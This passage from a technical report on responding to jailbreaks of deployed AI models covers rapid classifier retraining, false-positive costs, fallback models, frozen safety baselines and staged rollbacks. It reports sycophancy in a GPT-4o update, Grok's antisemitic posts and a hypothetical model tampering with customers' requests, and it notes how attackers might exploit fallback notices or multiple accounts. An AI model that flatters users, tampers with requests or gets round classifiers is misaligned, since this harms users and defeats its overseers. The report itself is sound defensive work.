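Retraining a classifier is the most precise of these fixes, and it no longer has to take weeks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated process at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Sangfor has used it since April 2026 to update a small classifier that protects its customers' AI applications.

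1. **Collect.** Staff confirm that the classifier has failed, describe the failure and gather at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. For new jailbreak techniques, the examples come from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Sangfor deliberately leaves confirmation to people, because an attacker who could slip false examples into the process could corrupt the classifier.
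2. **Generate variants.** For a new jailbreak technique, language models work out what the examples have in common and apply the same disguise to other requests, both harmful and harmless. They produce about 4,000 samples in five hours. Without the harmless ones, the classifier might learn to block the disguise itself.
3. **Select.** The system checks the samples for errors and then runs the current classifier on each of them eight times. It keeps every sample that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. This takes about three hours.
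4. **Retrain.** The system trains a fresh classifier on the new samples and on everything it kept from earlier rounds, in about six hours. It starts from the original base model each time, so Sangfor can discard a bad round without side effects.
5. **Test.** The new classifier must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. A near miss leads to about eight hours of corrective training, and a score below 90 sends the process back to step 2. After two failures, staff take over.
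6. **Release.** The new version replaces the old one, and monitoring continues.

The score is F1, which combines the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches with the share of its blocks that are correct.

Step 3 is needed because the classifier tended to fail in one direction on each threat. Before patching, it missed more than half of the harmful requests about gambling and wrongly blocked two-thirds of the harmless role-play requests. The hard samples for each threat were therefore mostly harmful or mostly harmless, and a classifier trained only on them scored eight or nine points lower than one also trained on some easy samples.

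A round takes 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. In two months, the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the sample-writing models handled badly.

These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and its task was easier than Anthropic's in some ways. The six threats the team describes in detail include misinformation and help with gambling, and the process covers only single requests and single exchanges, although serious cyberattacks take many. Anthropic took eighteen days to announce its retrained classifier for Fable 5, but it spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, whose researchers had reported the jailbreak. Sangfor's experience suggests that training need not be the slowest step.

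### Whether a patch stops new variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had already tested how much a defence could learn from very few examples. They took six known jailbreaking strategies and three models of the time, including GPT-4o, each behind a classifier that screened incoming prompts. They gave the defence as few as one successful attack per strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants for each strategy, in the style of the example but with a different harmful request. The team retrained the classifier on these variants and on ordinary user queries, then adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

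With one example per strategy, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks using the same strategies, and by more than 15 for attacks using modified strategies that the defence had not seen. Much of this reduction came from the generated variants. Averaged over both kinds of attack, 12% succeeded when the classifier trained on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when it had the full set of variants.

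The team also tried simpler defences. Text-matching rules worked well against familiar attacks but much less well against modified ones. Another defence added protective wording to the user's prompt, which is similar to changing an instruction. It beat both the rules and the retrained classifier when there were no variants of the attack to learn from, but barely improved as variants became available. This is consistent with using an instruction for the first few hours and a classifier after that.

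The experiment favoured the defence in some ways. It assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. The harmless queries used to measure wrong refusals came from the same collection as the training queries, so the small measured rise in refusals may understate the true one. The modified attacks were also fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design around it.

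Later work has tested both noticing a new attack and learning to block it. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, on 100 harmful prompts. It blocked 72% of them in plain English, but only 50%, 20% and 12% after the team disguised them in three ways. The team then built a classifier that flags unfamiliar prompts and trains on them. This classifier typically needed two small updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, and it kept an F1 score of 85 on ordinary prompts.

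When Ming and colleagues tried the same method on Sangfor's six threats, it never detected two of them. Both were kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, so the prompts didn't look unusual. The comparison comes from a team with a rival system, but the explanation is convincing. A method that detects unusual prompts can't find harm that looks normal, so someone has to report it.

Sangfor's results suggest that patches can generalise to close variants of an attack. The team rebuilt three published attacks that used the same general techniques as the ones it had patched, and kept them out of training. The final classifier scored 94, 97 and 92 on them. Two scores are below the 95 that Sangfor requires on a new threat before release, but all three are well above the original classifier's 75, 82 and 71.

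Patches did far less against techniques they didn't target. Over five rounds of patches aimed at other threats, the classifier's score on harmful requests disguised as mathematics rose only from 58 to 69. It reached 97 after Sangfor patched that technique directly.

There is less evidence for larger models, but it supports the same conclusion. An attacker using the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated testing had found for GPT-5.6 Sol could at first complete 10% of the hacking tasks in OpenAI's evaluation, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI also worked to fix each jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. A developer that patches a jailbreak should therefore expect to see variants of it.

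### What a patch costs harmless users

Because almost all requests are harmless, even a small rise in a classifier's false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks) affects many people. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. After a jailbreak, the developer makes the classifier stricter, which raises the share of malicious requests it catches from 90% to 99% and its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 2%. Each day, the classifier then catches 90 more malicious requests but wrongly blocks about 150,000 more harmless ones.

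| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 900 | 990 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,995 | 199,980 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.8% | 0.5% |

With the stricter setting, the developer stops 90 more malicious requests a day but also blocks about 150,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,700 for each extra malicious request. That may be a good trade if the 90 requests concern nerve agents, but a bad one if they concern software flaws that any scanner can find. Monitoring also becomes harder, because about one in 200 blocked requests would be malicious, instead of one in 57.

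A good test score doesn't rule this problem out. Sangfor's patched classifier scored 98.6 on the gambling threat while wrongly blocking 1.5% of the harmless test requests. In the example, that rate would mean 150,000 wrong blocks a day. Everyday traffic probably contains fewer difficult cases than Sangfor's test, so its rate should be lower, but a developer would have to measure it to know.

Anthropic says Fable 5's patch, a retrained classifier, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Fable 5.

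### Fallback for a single request

A blocked request can go to another model instead of being refused. Fable 5 automatically falls back to the weaker Opus 4.8, and in August Anthropic said that blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. OpenAI instead lets GPT-5.6 users choose whether to retry a prompt on a less capable model, both in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. It offers this option because Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and so also inconvenience harmless users more.

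With fallback, most of the 150,000 requests in the example would still get an answer, so a developer can set a wider safety margin. Fallback affects specialists most. In August, Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

Fallback limits an attacker to what the weaker model can do, which may still be enough for the attacker's purpose. In the June report, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same ones. A request that the new classifier blocks therefore goes to a model that can fulfil it, unless that model's own safeguards intervene. Anthropic can fairly answer that this shows how little the jailbreak unlocked. After a more serious jailbreak, though, the developer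 would need to check that the technique doesn't also work on the fallback model, and that the weaker model's best answer is harmless enough.

Notifying Fable 5 users of the fallback also helps attackers, because someone refining a jailbreak learns after each attempt whether the classifier caught it. OpenAI gave its outside testers live feedback on classifier decisions to help them find weak points, and Fable 5's notice gives attackers a crude version of that feedback. Removing the notice would leave honest users unsure which model had answered them, which is probably worse.

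### How fast a fix has to be

How long a developer can spend on a patch depends on how soon the jailbreak could lead to harm. According to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a response that takes a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak could let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, but a novice might need months to carry out an attack, which would leave the developer time to react. In one of the paper's simulations, the risk exceeds the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears.

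Peng and colleagues similarly argue that patching after the fact works best when each failure does little damage and an attacker needs to use the jailbroken model for a long time. It may be inadequate when a single answer can directly cause serious harm.

In the three-month simulation, both Sangfor's one-day patch and Anthropic's eighteen-day patch would arrive in time, but if harm could follow within days, only Sangfor's would. Anthropic says that for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It could widen the safety margin within hours and accept more false positives while it trains a better classifier. If the technique still works after that, the developer has to return all users to an earlier version or withdraw the model.

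## What a frozen safety baseline is

A developer can roll back only to an earlier version that it can still run and trust. A frozen safety baseline is an earlier production configuration that the developer has tested, recorded and kept unchanged for this purpose. Any change, even an improvement, creates a new configuration that needs its own tests and record.

No standard or AI developer appears to use the phrase "frozen safety baseline", but keeping an earlier version to restore is ordinary engineering practice. Under NIST's security control *Retention of Previous Configurations*, organisations keep earlier baseline configurations, including the hardware, software, configuration files and documentation, "to support rollback". NIST defines a baseline configuration as a documented, formally reviewed and agreed specification, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53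 CM-2*. SPARTA, a catalogue of space security measures, recommends that spacecraft operators keep at least two previous versions of all software. Following these controls would let an AI developer restore the right files, but the developer also needs evidence of how the restored model responds to attack.

The nearest official concept in AI is the "safe reference model" in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer can skip some of the risk assessment for a new model if it is similar to, and no more capable than, a reference model whose risks are acceptable. The reference model is only a standard of comparison, so the developer doesn't have to keep it ready to serve users.

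### What to freeze and record

| Component | What to record | What can happen if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An exact copy, with a way to detect alterations | The model refuses different requests |
| Instructions | The full system prompt and any text the product adds | One line changes how the model answers |
| Classifiers | Versions, thresholds and the policy behind them | Requests that failed in testing now get through |
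| Tool permissions | Which tools the model has, and when it must ask first | A model tested as a chatbot can act on live systems |
| Routing | Which requests go to which servers and models | Users reach a model nobody tested for the purpose |
| Sampling and serving | How the system picks each next word, how long the model reasons, the software and the chips | The same prompt gets different answers |
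| Test results | Prompts, scores, dates, numbers of attempts and known jailbreaks | Nobody can tell whether the restored version behaves as before |

A frozen baseline needs to include more than the model's weights. For example, a developer might test a version in March with a classifier that blocks every request scoring above 0.5 for risk, then raise the threshold to 0.8 in May to reduce false positives. In June, after a jailbreak, it reloads the March weights but forgets to reset the threshold. The classifier now allows a prompt scoring 0.6 that it would have blocked in March, even though the weights are identical.

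In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three infrastructure faults, none of which would have been fixed by reloading the weights. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The third could drop the most probable next word from consideration.

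A workaround that Anthropic installed in December 2024 had accidentally hidden the third fault. Anthropic removed the workaround in August because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. A developer that records only the parts it considers safeguards could easily lose a patch like this one. Anthropic also runs Claude on three types of hardware, each with its own optimisations, so test results from one may not hold on another.

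A single instruction can also affect a model's performance. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line limiting the length of answers to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, two models scored 3% lower on one of them, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The change did not affect customers who used the same models through the API.

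Anthropic described these faults as problems of quality, not safety. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a safety failure in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If that account is right, older weights with the same prompt might well have produced similar posts.

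### Versions that are not baselines

The previous release can serve as a baseline only if the developer has kept and tested the whole configuration. In April 2025, OpenAI returned ChatGPT users to an earlier version of GPT-4o because an update had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no deployment test for this behaviour, so it relied on users' experience when it chose the earlier version. That experience was good evidence because ordinary users had noticed the problem. Months of ordinary use are much weaker evidence of resistance to jailbreaks, because most users never attempt them.

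Business customers can often pin a dated model version, so that their software requests that version by its exact name. *Model Rollback Velocity*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends pinning because a provider can point a general name at a new version without the customer noticing. But pinning doesn't freeze the rest of the configuration. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours after Anthropic changed its serving software, which pinning Opus 4.1 would not have prevented. Pinning also keeps a customer on a vulnerable version after a jailbreak until the developer intervenes.

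A baseline has to handle all the traffic, including long autonomous tasks, whereas a fallback model for single requests, such as Opus 4.8 for Fable 5, handles only the requests that a classifier diverts to it. A developer can use one model for both purposes but needs to test it for both.

Finally, during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better answers, developers often keep a frozen copy of the model and penalise the new version for drifting too far from it. This copy is also called a reference model, but it never serves users, and its developer may not have tested it for safety.

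### The Simplex precedent

Engineers have long built systems in which a simple component takes over when a complex one fails. Sha (2001) called this "using simplicity to control complexity". In his Simplex architecture for control systems, a complex controller gives the best performance, a simple and reliable one stands by, and a safety check determines which one is in control.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, while separate, verified code prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any. When the fast program finishes, the verified code quickly checks that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the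 slow program sorts the items. The final list is always correct, whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

An aircraft can't check whether each steering command is ideal, so the safety check rejects any command that might take the aircraft outside the conditions in which the simple backup controller could keep it stable. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

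Developers of AI models can adopt that last rule. If customers build products that work only with the newest model, rolling back to the baseline will break those products. A developer could limit this by testing important customer tasks on the baseline before releasing a new feature.

The comparison fails in other ways. An older language model is neither simple nor verified. It may have a long record, like the 747's control laws, but nobody can prove what it will do with a new prompt. There is also no equivalent of the safety check. It is easy to check that a list is in order, but no classifier can reliably recognise every harmful answer; if one could, the jailbreak would not have worked.

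Sha also requires the simple component to keep working despite all the faults the engineers have planned for. Two models from one developer may share training data and methods, so a prompt that defeats one may defeat the other. Rollback also starts after the harmful answers have gone out, whereas the check in Simplex stops a dangerous command before it takes effect. The simple controller then carries on from the present state, which Sha calls "forward recovery".

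A fixed message saying that the model is unavailable comes closest to Sha's standard. It is simple, and engineers can verify that it contains nothing dangerous. Simplex is therefore a better precedent for withdrawal than for rollback, although an aircraft needs a backup controller that can keep it flying.

### What a version needs to qualify

A baseline version needs a known safety record, including test results for the full configuration, a history of incidents in service, and a list of known jailbreaks with their grades. The European Commission's chapter is too lenient for this purpose, because a model can count as a safe reference model without a full assessment if it was on the market before the chapter was published. But the chapter also usefully requires that there be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable. A newly confirmed jailbreak that also works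 on the older model could provide such grounds.

The frozen version also needs fresh tests against the confirmed jailbreak, because its safety record can't cover a technique discovered after that record was made. Testers should run the technique and its variants on the restored configuration. The older model might comply with the same prompt but be unable to give a useful answer.

The developer also needs enough computing capacity to serve the frozen version to everyone. According to tianpan.co, operators typically shrink the old model's capacity once the new one handles half the traffic, and the blog recommends paying for spare capacity in advance. A developer may be able to reuse the servers that ran the vulnerable model, but it should check beforehand whether the older version runs on them and how many users each server can support.

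Lastly, the baseline needs an owner who keeps the copy intact, reruns the tests and has the authority to declare the baseline unfit. The developer should appoint the owner before an incident, as part of the preparation that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, the only person who knows how to run the old version may have moved to another team by the time an emergency occurs.

If several versions meet these conditions, the most recent is usually best because rolling back to it takes the least away from users. Keeping two, as SPARTA recommends for spacecraft operators, lets the developer use the older one if the jailbreak works on the newer one.

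### How a baseline goes stale

A baseline can become unsafe even if nobody changes it, because attackers find new techniques and the developer may tighten its policy on what the model should refuse. The baseline can also become unusable, for example if the developer retires the chips it runs on or customers come to depend on newer features.

The EU's chapter requires developers to update the safety reports on their most capable models every six months, but exempts a model whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. A frozen baseline would normally be exempt, so a developer that relied only on this schedule could go years without retesting it. A separate rule requires an update when there is reason to think the original safety case no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident involving a similar model. It would be safer to retest the baseline on a fixed schedule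 and after every confirmed jailbreak of a related model.

The chapter also gives a developer six months to respond when a reference model loses its status, either by finding another reference model or by fully assessing any model that relied on the comparison. Six months may be reasonable for paperwork, but a developer needs a replacement within hours during an incident.

### Whether the classifiers should stay frozen

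The classifiers are frozen because the developer tested the whole combination, and small changes can interact. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic. A replacement classifier can also miss things the old one caught. Sangfor's process, for instance, allows slightly worse performance on older threats.

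But a developer would be knowingly reopening a vulnerability if it restored a classifier that can't detect a known attack. That would be hard to defend for any serious jailbreak.

One compromise is to add a new classifier while keeping the old one, and to block a request or answer if either flags it. Within a single exchange, the combination still blocks everything the old configuration blocked, provided the rest of the configuration stays the same. The drawback is more false positives. If the old classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and the new one 1%, together they wrongly block between 1% and 1.5%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

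This doesn't work for every classifier. The ones OpenAI uses to read a model's internal activity depend on that model, so a version trained for the current model may be useless on the baseline. The developer would have to train another on the older weights, ideally in advance.

The developer should therefore be able to change the classifiers while the weights and the rest of the configuration stay fixed. Each change should produce a new, numbered baseline with its own test results, and the developer should keep the old one in case the change causes problems. This fits NIST's approach, in which organisations create new baselines as their systems change.

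### Hard cases

The first model of a new capability class has no predecessor of equal capability. For Fable 5, the obvious candidate for a baseline was the weaker Opus 4.8, which might have satisfied the safety conditions but couldn't do all the same work. The developer can freeze the launch configuration on the first day, which will help if a later change introduces a weakness but not if a jailbreak has worked since launch. The developer could also prepare a restricted mode with the same weights, stricter classifiers and no tools. This mode is not yet a baseline because it has no record in service, but the developer could build that record by using it for a small share of users during the launch.

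A baseline will usually have known jailbreaks of its own. Developers expect to find some in every model, so their presence can't disqualify a baseline. The developer should compare what the known jailbreaks unlock on each version. It is better to move users to an older model with three public jailbreaks graded CJS-1 than to leave them on a current one with an unfixed CJS-4. If the older model has an unfixed CJS-3, the choice is much harder, and withdrawal may be better than either.

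Returning the main service to older weights does not change the copies that customers have fine-tuned from the newer weights on their own examples, and those copies may still be open to the jailbreak. Retraining them from the older weights would produce models that nobody has tested. It therefore makes sense to treat each copy as a separate version of the model, as the EU's chapter does with versions fine-tuned for different purposes. The developer could keep any copies that customers still have from the older model as part of the baseline. It would have to suspend access to the rest or test each one separately.

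Stored memory can't be frozen in the same way, because users add to it every day, and what a system remembers can change its behaviour even when the weights stay the same. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. In spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning during a task, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.

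After a rollback, the older model may still read text that helps a jailbreak work, either because an attacker saved it to memory or because it appears in a conversation that began on the newer model. Restoring an old copy of everyone's memory would remove the saved text but also delete what honest users have saved since. The developer can instead freeze the rules for reading and writing memory, and test the baseline with memory switched on and off. After a jailbreak, the developer could switch memory off and start new conversations until it has checked what the older model would read.

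## How a rollback is carried out

A developer with a tested baseline still has to move every user onto it, possibly while attackers are using the jailbreak. The best-documented rollback is OpenAI's April 2025 reversal of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI reversed the update because it made the model sycophantic, meaning too quick to agree with users, not because of a jailbreak.

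There appears to be no public record of a developer rolling back a deployed model because of a jailbreak. The closest case is Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew rather than rolled back. CNAS lists possible responses to a jailbreak, from a patch to cutting off public access, but rollback isn't among them. The procedure below therefore combines the GPT-4o case with general incident guidance and inferences from how these services work.

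### The GPT-4o rollback

The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and the other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed these results against the testers' subjective impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

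| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users are back on the earlier version, and paid users follow |

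Users noticed the problem quickly. VentureBeat (2025) describes a widely shared post in which ChatGPT praised a joke business idea and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In another case, the model praised the clarity of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. OpenAI monitored feedback and its own data over the weekend, and by Sunday it had enough evidence to act.

OpenAI changed the system prompt first because that was quick, and says this reduced much of the harm. Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences, according to Fortune (2025). The claim is unverified but is consistent with OpenAI's account.

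Changing the system prompt was unlikely to be enough. According to The Decoder (2025), former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin suggested that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights and cannot simply be switched off. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, also said that system prompts are too blunt to control subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully.

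The full rollback took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributes to keeping the service stable and avoiding new faults. On Tuesday afternoon, chief executive Sam Altman said the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that paid users would follow, "hopefully later today", according to Fortune. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that everyone was on the older version by late Tuesday. OpenAI has not explained why free users went first.

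Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be minor.

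### What carries over to a jailbreak

The basic sequence would also suit a jailbreak. The developer makes a quick change to limit the harm, then moves users to the earlier version in stages.

A jailbreak differs from the April sycophancy fault mainly because an attacker wants to keep using it. When a model is sycophantic with everyone, moving half the users to the baseline removes roughly half the harm. After a jailbreak, an attacker with several accounts can look for one that still reaches the vulnerable version, so much of the danger may remain until the last account has moved. If the April fault had been a jailbreak, anyone with a paid subscription could have kept using it after the rollback reached free users.

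A jailbreak is also harder to notice than the sycophancy, which ordinary users saw in their own conversations. It may be visible only to the attacker and to the developer through its monitoring systems. OpenAI has described only the ChatGPT rollback, so the case doesn't show how to roll back the model for business customers who have pinned a version or who buy access through another company.

### Who decides, and on what trigger

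In its guidance on AI incidents, Microsoft recommends that one person be clearly in command. This incident commander combines the advice of specialists and doesn't need to have the most technical expertise.

The developer should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, the trigger is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. In response, the developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the current model available only to safety-critical customers, and returns everyone else to the previous generation. A developer that grades jailbreaks by severity could write a more general rule, such as rolling back if a jailbreak graded CJS-3 or above still works four hours after confirmation.

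Someone with authority has to be available at all times. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts giving unrelated answers between one and two in the morning. When users have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off all but essential customers. By five o'clock, the security team has concluded that someone is tampering with customers' requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without further approval. (The culprit turns out to be the model itself.)

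Developers could also let more people trigger a response. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and Amazon's support staff can withdraw a product after reports of defects. Microsoft argues that an unnecessary alarm does little harm, while a late one can do a great deal. This is true of alarms, but it applies less to rollbacks because an unnecessary rollback disrupts every customer. It makes sense to let any employee raise an alarm, let the staff on duty restrict a feature, and reserve a full rollback for the incident commander or a deputy.

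### Saving the evidence

Before changing the servers, staff should save the faulty configuration and the logs of the jailbreak. Without the exact configuration, they may be unable to reproduce the fault or test whether a repair works. The logs should include the prompts and answers, the classifiers' scores, the accounts involved and the model version that produced the answers.

Microsoft warns that privacy measures such as minimal logging and short retention leave investigators with less evidence, and advises companies to resolve the conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident. Anthropic retains Fable 5 data for 30 days, so a jailbreak confirmed 25 days after an attacker first used it would leave the company five days to save the earliest evidence. The developer should therefore suspend routine deletion of the relevant logs as soon as someone reports a suspected jailbreak.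 It should also restrict access to the saved files, which contain a working jailbreak and users' private conversations.

Collecting evidence shouldn't hold up the response for long. Microsoft advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes leave an intruder undisturbed to learn who they are and what they want. That is reasonable if the intruder can do little damage in the meantime, but with a serious jailbreak, every further answer the model gives could be harmful.

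### Testing the baseline first

Testers next check the baseline against the confirmed jailbreak. If it fails, the developer may need an older one or a withdrawal.

Even a baseline that was sound when the developer froze it may not solve the problem. The practitioner article *The AI Rollback Ritual* (tianpan.co) recommends running a saved set of test cases on the old configuration before moving all users to it, because that configuration may already contain the fault, or the cause may lie elsewhere. For example, if a jailbreak depends on a search tool that both versions use, going back to older weights would disrupt everyone and leave the jailbreak working.

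The developer needs temporary safeguards while these tests run. Microsoft aims to reduce ongoing harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs, filtering outputs or restricting access. It spends the next 24 hours looking for related cases and widening the restrictions, then makes slower repairs such as updating classifiers. OpenAI's late-night change to the system prompt was a similar stopgap.

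### Moving traffic in stages

The blog post suggests sending 10% of traffic to the old configuration, watching it for 30 minutes, and then moving the rest if no problems appear. This is one practitioner's advice to companies that build on other developers' models, but the principle is sound. A small first stage can reveal crashes, slow answers and broken customer products before they affect everyone. It reveals little about resistance to jailbreaks, because there may be no attack during those 30 minutes.

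Spare capacity determines how fast the remaining traffic can move to the baseline. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers, has another 100 spare, and takes 20 minutes to load the baseline onto a group of servers. Staff load the baseline onto the spare servers and move a tenth of the traffic there, which frees another 100 servers for the next round. Moving all the traffic takes ten rounds, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. With 500 spare servers, it would take two rounds, or 40 minutes. A developer short of servers could free some by temporarily lowering usage limits.

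The order of the stages should reflect the risk. Accounts that monitoring has linked to the jailbreak should move first, followed by those with access to powerful tools. Safety-critical customers may need to move later if an abrupt change could endanger people and the developer can protect their accounts in the meantime.

For the most severe jailbreaks, the developer can switch off the vulnerable version at once and restore access as baseline servers become ready. Users then have no service for a while, but attackers lose access to the vulnerable version at the start of the rollback instead of the end.

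### Running sessions, agents and caches

Sending new requests to the baseline may not stop work already in progress. An agent that started a six-hour task on the vulnerable version might keep using that version for hours. The developer can set a deadline by which every session must end or move to the baseline, and immediately stop any session linked to the jailbreak.

Stopping an agent abruptly can cause damage. If it is halfway through moving a customer's records to a new database, some records may exist in both places and others in neither. It is safer to pause each agent before its next action, save its progress, and let the customer choose whether to resume on the baseline or hand the task to a person. The baseline may misunderstand a plan that the newer model wrote, so some tasks will have to start again.

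Pausing the model does not stop programs it has already started on other computers. Staff should cancel the model's scheduled jobs and revoke the passwords and access keys it was using, where they control them. Customers have to do the same on their own systems.

Developers also need to clear caches, which temporarily store data so the system doesn't have to repeat work. A service that caches answers to common questions could keep returning an answer from the vulnerable version after that version is offline. A cache of classifier decisions could be worse, because a prompt that the old classifier approved might get through without the new one checking it. Servers may also cache the routing rules and keep sending requests to the old version until the cached copy expires.

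### Resellers and pinned versions

Some users reach a model through a cloud company or another partner. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a record of everyone with access, how they get it, where the model runs, and who holds a full copy of the weights. The developer can carry out the rollback itself if the partner only passes requests to the developer's servers. But when a partner runs its own copy, the partner's staff have to roll that copy back too, so the developer needs a contact there who can act at any hour.

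O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts permit emergency restrictions and include exceptions to any minimum-uptime guarantee. Without such exceptions, a developer might face financial pressure to restore a dangerous model.

When a customer has pinned the vulnerable version, the developer can return an error, which may break the customer's product, or redirect the request to the baseline, a model the customer did not choose. Redirecting is probably better for most customers if the response clearly identifies the substituted version. But a hospital that has approved only one version for a task may prefer an error, so the developer should ask such customers in advance which they prefer. Customers can make switching easier by storing the version name in a settings file, as the tianpan.co post recommends, so they can change it without releasing new software.

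### Telling users

O'Brien and colleagues recommend contacting customers in order of risk. Safety-critical users, such as the makers of mental health or cybersecurity apps, should hear first and learn what alternatives they have. Other business customers come next. For individual users, an email and a public announcement may be enough.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first notice about the April 2025 rollback, is a useful example of how to announce one. It first states that OpenAI has reversed the update and that people are using an earlier version, then describes the fault in one sentence. After a jailbreak, the developer should be equally clear about which version people are using and which features they have lost, but leave out details that would help someone repeat the attack. Microsoft recommends separating what a company knows from what it only suspects. For example,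 a developer might know that a jailbreak works but not whether anyone has used it to cause harm.

### Checking that the old configuration is gone

When all traffic appears to have moved, testers should try to reach the vulnerable version from outside. They can request it by its exact name, go through each reseller and region, use old versions of the app, and submit jobs to overnight queues. Wherever they get an answer, they should confirm which version produced it and run the jailbreak again. They should also check the copies used by staff and internal agents, which may be on a separate system that the public rollback didn't touch.

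Server logs provide a second check. If the faulty configuration has an identifying number, any answer logged with that number after the deadline means staff missed a route. The developer can then remove the configuration from all servers that handle requests, keeping only the restricted copy it saved as evidence.

Monitoring has to continue after these checks. A model can give different responses to the same prompt, so Microsoft recommends a watch period of sustained testing after each stage of a repair.

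### Preparation and rehearsals

A written plan may fail the first time a developer uses it, for instance because an access key has expired or the baseline no longer fits on the available servers. A rehearsal can reveal such problems. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, asked leading developers how they had prepared for emergencies. Its questions covered whether they had tested a worldwide rollback within 12 hours, including versions used inside the company, in the past year, whether they had run a live drill in the same period, and whether they had a formal plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.

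Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, ticked every item, while Anthropic ticked none and referred to its published documents instead. OpenAI replied in its own words that it can quickly roll back models worldwide and has response leads and on-call staff. No answer appears for Google DeepMind or Meta. The survey shows only what the companies were willing to claim about themselves.

OpenAI's example was the GPT-4o rollback, which is better evidence than a drill in one respect, because the company had to roll back a service with about 500 million weekly users. But the rollback took around 24 hours, twice the survey's limit.

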